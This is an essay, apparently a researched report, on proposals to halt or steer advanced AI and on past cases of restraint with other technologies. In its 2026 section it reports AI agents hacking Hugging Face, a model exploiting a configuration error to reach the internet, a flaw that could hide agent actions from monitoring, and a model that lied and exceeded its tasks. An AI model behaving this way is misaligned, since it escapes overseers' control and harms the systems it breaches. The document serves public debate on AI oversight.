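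The low limit on chips leaves a wide safety margin. At typical efficiency, 16 of the chips that companies used in 2023 would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. Someone could hide a few servers, but they would have to hide hundreds of chips to finish a forbidden run within a few months.

The ban on research is necessary because better software would weaken the limit. If efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, the same number of calculations would achieve about 250 times as much after three years. Progress would probably be slower without large experiments, but governments would still have to police research as well as chips. Policing research would restrict scientific freedom, and compliance would be much harder to verify than it is for chips.

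Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because AI could bring great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a treaty to halt could work even if countries didn't trust each other or care about humanity, as long as their leaders believed that superintelligence would kill them too, whoever built it. This is a good answer for leaders who think disaster is nearly certain, but a leader who saw a 5 per cent chance of disaster and a 95 per cent chance of ruling the world might be tempted to cheat. Attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres to enforce the treaty could also start the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

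Some American politicians want to start with a national law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. It would cover the companies that were leading at the time, but without agreements abroad, developers in other countries could continue.

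### Building only tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would ban a narrower class of systems. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he distinguishes three properties of AI: autonomy, generality and high capability. A program that plays the board game Go very well has high capability but little generality. Aguirre would place few restrictions on systems with only one of these properties, very carefully manage those with two, and ban those that fully combine all three. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI".

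He would enforce the ban with limits on computing power and security features built into chips. More autonomous tools would also need a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Ideally, developers would prove mathematically that a person can always switch the system off. They can do this for short programs today, but nobody knows how to do it for a large AI model.

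A tool can easily become an agent. If a model only answers questions, someone can write a short program that prompts it for the next step, carries out the answer and repeats. By 2026 companies depended on agents for much of their programming, so a ban on agents would take away something they already valued. A limit on computing power would avoid arguments about what counts as an agent, but better software would gradually make the limit less effective.

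Aguirre accepts that some cures would arrive later. He thinks the delay is worthwhile because humanity can wait for a safe superintelligence and "almost everyone" will still benefit, whereas a mistake could kill everyone. "Almost everyone" understates the loss. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent every death, which is a very generous assumption, a ten-year delay would mean 600 million avoidable deaths, around 7 per cent of the people now alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 7 percentage points.

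### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares would use some of the time gained by a halt to make people more intelligent. They explain their reasons in If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?*:

1. People could probably work out how to build a safe superintelligence, but today's researchers are nowhere near doing so.
2. Researchers also can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely seems convincing, much as alchemists thought they were close to making gold.
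3. An AI that could solve the problem for them would be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.
4. Somewhat enhanced people would share other people's basic emotions and motives, so they would be easier to trust with the work.

Advocates of enhancing human intelligence hope that people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves. This is the weakest part of the argument, because intelligence and wisdom are only weakly related in existing tests, and nobody knows whether this would change far above the normal range of intelligence.

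The more common objection to human enhancement is that it would take too long. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it is not a plan for surviving the next few years and could not win a race against AI companies. They say the enhanced researchers might need years or decades for their work, and that governments would have to halt AI development first. If the first enhanced researchers started work around 2060 and needed fifteen years, the halt would have to last almost half a century.

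Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a halt is necessary whatever people do next, and that those who dislike human enhancement can still support a halt. They also think enhancement would be valuable for its own sake. However, the enhanced researchers won't be ready in time if a halt can't last for decades, and the long wait is unnecessary if superintelligence can be made safe without them. The plan therefore helps most if people can cooperate for fifty years but can't make superintelligence safe with their present abilities.

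Enhanced people could also use their advantage to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend choosing people who are visibly generous, raising their intelligence slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. Nielsen adds that enhancement could help against an AI with bad goals but also give people new ways to misuse technology. Both dangers seem smaller in a closely supervised research team than in a whole population.

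### Helping people make better decisions

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt want to use AI itself to improve human decisions. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they argue that people should speed up the AI applications that would help most with the dangers ahead. These include:

- tools that help people foresee problems, such as forecasting systems and assistants that check evidence
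- tools that help people agree, such as an AI negotiator that looks for a deal two rival countries would both prefer to a race
- tools for particular dangers, such as automated research on AI safety

Developers could speed up the arrival of protective AI tools by collecting suitable training data, building convenient software around existing models and devoting more computing power to these uses. None of this requires enforcement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect it to change the overall course of AI much, but they think a difference of a few months could mean that a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses.

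Suppose that in 24 months AI will be able to help amateurs design viruses, and that a system for spotting such attempts is 27 months away. Finishing the system six months sooner would have it ready in month 21. But if governments then needed a year to adopt it, protection would begin in month 33, nine months too late. Spending on training officials and changing purchasing rules may therefore save as much time as spending on research.

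Aguirre supports similar tools, including AI systems that trace a claim back to its original data and assistants with a legal duty to put the user's interests before the provider's. Such a duty would counter the commercial incentive to flatter users, at least if courts could recognise when an answer put the provider first.

The strongest objection is that effective planning tools also help people with harmful plans. A negotiating system that could help rival companies reach a safety agreement could also help plotters organise a coup. Supporters can choose applications, such as checking public claims or monitoring a treaty, that are less useful for secret or aggressive purposes. Even the best of these tools can only give advice. If an AI forecast a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a company that expected to win the race could still accept that risk.

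### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls bring both benefits and harms, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but they couldn't put one back. He gives the example of a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from glass, metal and a battery.

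If one ball in a thousand is black, the chance of drawing at least one is about 10 per cent after 100 draws and 63 per cent after 1,000. But earlier inventions can make later ones less dangerous, as when a vaccine exists before someone designs the virus. The risk need not approach certainty if such protections accumulate fast enough.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. At present, governments can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no authority can make every country cooperate, and some people among billions will want to do almost anything. He considers four remedies:

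1. restrict technological development
2. reduce the number of people with dangerous motives
3. create extremely effective preventive policing
4. create effective global governance

He thinks the first two would be hard to carry out thoroughly enough. Preventive policing could stop a lone attacker, and global governance could stop countries from starting a disastrous war or ignoring a shared danger. Together they might protect the world from most black balls.

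To illustrate such policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and alerts a human officer to suspicious behaviour. He roughly estimates the cost at less than 1 per cent of the world economy, so money might not be the main obstacle.

False alarms could be a larger problem. Suppose again that about 80 people worldwide tried to cause a catastrophe each year. If the system caught them all and wrongly suspected one innocent person in 100,000 each year, it would still suspect 80,000 innocent people, a thousand for every attacker. If a single attack could destroy civilisation, officers would be under pressure to detain suspects first rather than investigate them gently.

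Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the world is vulnerable, and he recognises that a tyrant could use a surveillance system. His argument gives governments a reason to develop ways to respond, but he leaves open whether that reason outweighs the danger of building them. Governments could also start with something narrower, such as monitoring the machines that make DNA, which would catch many biological attackers without recording anyone's conversations.

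### An AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested in 2012 that people might build an "AI nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans, to protect humanity while people worked out how to create superintelligence safely. The nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, while helping to end disease and poverty.

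Under Goertzel's proposal, the nanny would not change its own goals or quickly make itself smarter, and it would avoid actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It would also have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

People would need to make a powerful AI obey complicated rules for two centuries, which is much of the problem the nanny is supposed to give them time to solve. Goertzel's idea depends on a limited guardian being easier to design than a safe superintelligence. That may be true, since the guardian's goals wouldn't have to cover everything people will ever value. But a mistake in its definition of a threat could be just as hard to correct, because anyone who tried to change the definition might count as a threat.

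### The dangers of strong control

A world authority powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also oppress everyone. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that world government would make permanent dictatorship more likely, because a world dictatorship, unlike past ones, would have no freer and richer neighbours for its citizens to envy or escape to.

The table compares the chance of either a catastrophe or permanent tyranny over a century, assuming that global control prevents 90 per cent of catastrophes but adds a yearly chance of permanent tyranny.

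| Yearly risk without control | Yearly risk of tyranny under control | Disaster within a century without control | Disaster within a century with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 18% | 11% |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 18% | 27% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 63% | 33% |

With these numbers, control is worthwhile in a fairly safe world only if the risk of tyranny is very low, but a larger risk is worth accepting in a vulnerable world. Governments would have to choose without knowing which world they were in, and officials who wanted more power would have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Permanent tyranny is also rated no worse than extinction in the table, which some people would dispute.

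A well-meaning world authority could still make a mistake on a global scale. If one country bans a useful medicine, doctors elsewhere can show that it works, but a worldwide ban would leave nobody to provide that comparison. The authority would also forgo many beneficial technologies in order to avoid a catastrophic one, because people can't tell which kind a technology is before they develop it.

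Temporary control might become permanent. Goertzel's 200-year limit is meant to prevent this, and a human authority could have an expiry date too. But if that authority controls the world's police, surveillance and robots, nobody outside it has the power to enforce the date.

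## Has humanity steered powerful technologies before?

People have often slowed, limited or given up a technology without a world authority forcing them to. Vinge thought attempts to do this with superhuman intelligence would fail because the advantage in trade and war would be too great. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued against such fatalism in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists technologies that people have slowed or hardly pursued, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering.

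Another of Grace's examples is a vaccine against the bacterium that causes strep throat and rheumatic fever. After some children who received an experimental vaccine in the 1960s developed rheumatic fever, an American rule discouraged trials from 1979 until the mid-2000s. The bacterium was killing about half a million people a year. Grace claims only that such restraint is common, not that all of it was wise. She also argues that nobody has a real incentive to win a race to build something that would probably kill them, so convincing people of a danger can itself slow a technology down.

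AI Impacts has since collected cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, in which people left a feasible technology unused despite strong reasons to want it. The main criticism is that such a collection leaves out the failures. In 1899, for example, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop bombs from balloons for five years, but by 1915 German airships were bombing London. Nobody has counted the attempts at restraint, so the success rate is unknown. Thirty successes would be 75 per cent of 40 serious attempts, but only 5 per cent of 600. Some technologies on these lists were also expensive or unpopular, so leaving them alone took little restraint.

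The examples show that people can sometimes steer technology, but we can't use them to estimate how likely steering is to work for AI. It is more useful to ask what each attempt restrained, how long the restraint lasted, and what those who held back lost.

### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. Scientists generally complied. Seven months later, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous microbes, remained off limits.

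The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. It began relaxing them within three years, as scientists gained experience and found no unusual danger. Companies didn't need the grants but mostly followed the rules anyway.

The rules did slow some scientists down. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory that was secure enough to meet them. The experiment failed. Scientists working with the new company Genentech used DNA they had made chemically, which the rules didn't cover, and produced human insulin first.

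Asilomar was a fairly easy case, although people often cite it as a model for AI. Most of the scientists depended on the same funder, the full pause lasted only months, and everyone expected to resume the research. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Because the feared dangers never appeared, we can't tell whether scientists would have followed the rules if a dangerous experiment had also been extremely profitable.

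### The ozone layer

Limits on CFCs, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, have lasted much longer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon strengthened the agreement to an almost complete ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996.

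Several features of the treaty made it attractive to join:

- Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.
- Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply.
- Rich countries paid into a fund, now worth several billion dollars, that helped poorer ones switch.

The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so a handful of companies could make most of the switch away from them. These companies could also sell the substitutes, which kept the cost of giving up CFCs low. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has stopped using about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

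Scientists could also detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had used the chemical to make insulating foam. After the Chinese authorities acted, emissions fell quickly.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs, is the best evidence that countries can stop using a profitable technology almost completely. But 22 years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the ban in rich countries. The delay was tolerable because the ozone layer thinned slowly and can recover.

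### Nuclear weapons

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today, nine do. Governments have been much better at limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons than the number of weapons. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and about 12,000 remain.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to get them and accept inspections. In return, they can get help with nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Inspectors have something definite to look for, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either normally takes a large plant. American protection also made a bomb less necessary for countries such as Germany and Japan.

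The system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has serious gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But a country can give up nuclear weapons even after building them, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six bombs.

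Restraint may have left some countries much less safe. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, so we can't be sure that keeping them would have protected it. Other governments could still conclude that giving up nuclear weapons is dangerous.

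The leading nuclear powers still treat the spread of nuclear weapons as a shared problem even when they are rivals. According to *APEC Summit* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China pledged in November 2026 to discuss ways to prevent this spread.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and gained little from biological ones. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty, but at the same time it was building a secret network of laboratories and factories, many disguised as civilian biotechnology, that came to employ tens of thousands of people. The network produced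 anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but couldn't prove what had happened. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clearer after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

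The treaty had some value because it committed many other governments to giving up these weapons. However, one of its leading members broke it for about 17 years, and nobody could prove it. Biological weapons are hard to inspect for because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Negotiators worked on an inspection system in the 1990s, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it wouldn't catch cheats and could expose companies' secrets.

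### Cloned and edited babies

Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, although scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep almost thirty years ago. Many countries banned reproductive cloning soon afterwards. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, so a treaty can't explain the restraint. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018 but needed 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. No respectable clinic would offer people those odds, and hardly anyone needs cloning to have a child, so society has given up very little by holding back.

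Heritable editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, has more potential customers. In 2015, scientists at an international meeting said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before questions of safety and public agreement were settled. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. He had expected fame, but other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

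Laws elsewhere are also strict. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Françoise Baylis and colleagues, 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials.

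As far as anyone knows, these rules have held back other scientists since 2018. But they are under more pressure as the technique improves and companies begin to research it. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. A moratorium works best while the method is still too dangerous to sell, and it will be harder to maintain once a company can show that the method is reasonably safe.

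### Who held back on AI in 2026?

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for its models. In February 2026 it dropped the promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies partly on a public list of safety goals, which it can change. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal nearly three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its filters on biological weapons. A list like this can improve safety, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop if it misses a goal.

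A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes both pauses as responses to agents that had taken unauthorised action on the internet. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety rules.

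OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, the company cut the models off from the internet, had teams of agents look for ways out, and fixed the flaws they found.

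Outsiders couldn't confirm that this was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

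OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Seven weeks later the company released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity, a small Russian-language technology site, reports in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. The cancellation may well have kept a less reliable model from the public, but it did little to slow the growth of AI's abilities.

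### Anthropic's longer delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if its safety work isn't good enough by then. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic used the time to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

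Anthropic says no incident forced this pause, unlike the summer ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese rival kept working at full speed, six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

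Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. The company had also mentioned the delay in a document for investors a month before presenting it to the public as a safety measure, and it released two new models on 9 November. The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because false statements to investors carry legal risks. The delay is probably real, but other companies can't rely on Anthropic's promise because they have no way to check it.

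Holding back did not obviously hurt Anthropic's shareholders. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. A delay long enough for a rival to take its customers would be a harder test.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. The pledge dropped in February was meant to answer much the same question.

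### The accord and the dialogue

In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and doesn't specify what auditors must test.

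The government and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies should hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for their controls, and their board committees should have met. Two months after the signing, none of these deadlines had arrived. A new federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord could make outside audits normal across the industry, but it does not limit how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may improve it.

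The United States and China agreed in late September to hold talks on "super intelligence" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The plans included a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release.

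Trump and Xi Jinping then met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control.

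The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of closer cooperation but no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the American government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent still wanted American companies to keep their lead. Like the treaty the Soviet Union broke, the promise about military decisions has no announced way to verify it. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

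### What the successes had in common

Attempts at restraint have been most successful when other people could detect violations, only a few producers had to change, users had an acceptable substitute, and the technology had little military value.

| Technology | Can outsiders see violations? | Few producers? | Good substitute? | Low military value? | How well restraint worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
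| Early genetic engineering | Mostly | Yes | Yes, safer experiments | Yes, for most of the work the rules covered | Well, for a few years |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost completely |
| Nuclear weapons | Often | Yes | For some, an ally's protection | No | Slowed their spread |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | Yes, one government | Yes, nuclear weapons | Soviet leaders thought not | Failed |
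| Human cloning and embryo editing | Sometimes, after a birth | Fewer than for IVF | Usually, IVF and embryo testing | Yes | Well so far, with one known violator |
| Advanced AI | Data centres yes, software mostly no | Yes, for now | For many uses, narrower AI | No | Short voluntary pauses |
| Embryo selection for IQ | No | No, many clinics can take part | None with a similar effect | Mostly, for now | Patchy national limits |

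Visibility seems to matter most. Nuclear weapons have enormous military value, but inspections and a shortage of bomb material still slowed their spread. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons as a substitute for biological ones, but it could secretly violate the ban on biological weapons. With only five historical cases, nobody can reliably separate the effects of these conditions, and a different choice of cases could make another condition look more important.

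Advanced AI is more like nuclear weapons than like CFCs. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, and very few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them, so governments could monitor the hardware and bargain over it. But better software keeps reducing the computing power an AI model needs, while uranium doesn't become easier to turn into a bomb every few months. A limit on AI would therefore need to be revised more often than the nuclear treaty has been. Companies would also have more to gain by escaping the limit, because AI earns money and a nuclear warhead only costs money to keep.

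Timing is another difference. Governments had 22 years between the warning about CFCs and the ban in rich countries, and they could strengthen the treaty as evidence arrived. If research became much faster, they might have to settle on limits for AI within months, before the effects were clear enough to produce agreement. This would be an especially severe form of the Collingridge dilemma. The pauses of 2026 show that a company can stop part of its training quickly after it notices a problem, but not that it would stay stopped for a year while its competitors carried on.

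Some methods of human enhancement are easier to restrain than others. Cloning and gene editing have been fairly easy to restrain because they are dangerous to the child and most parents have alternatives. A ban on embryo selection would be difficult to enforce because the procedure uses ordinary IVF, parents can send the genetic data to a company abroad, and a child selected as an embryo for its predicted IQ looks like any other child. Making eggs from stem cells would need specialised laboratories, at least at first, and regulators could license those much more easily than they could police what parents do with data.

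The military advantage of smarter children also arrives slowly, because the children have to grow up first. If one government started a large programme, its rivals would have plenty of time to notice and negotiate. If they decided to compete instead, they would have little chance of catching up, because a country that began ten years later would remain about ten years behind unless it found a faster method.
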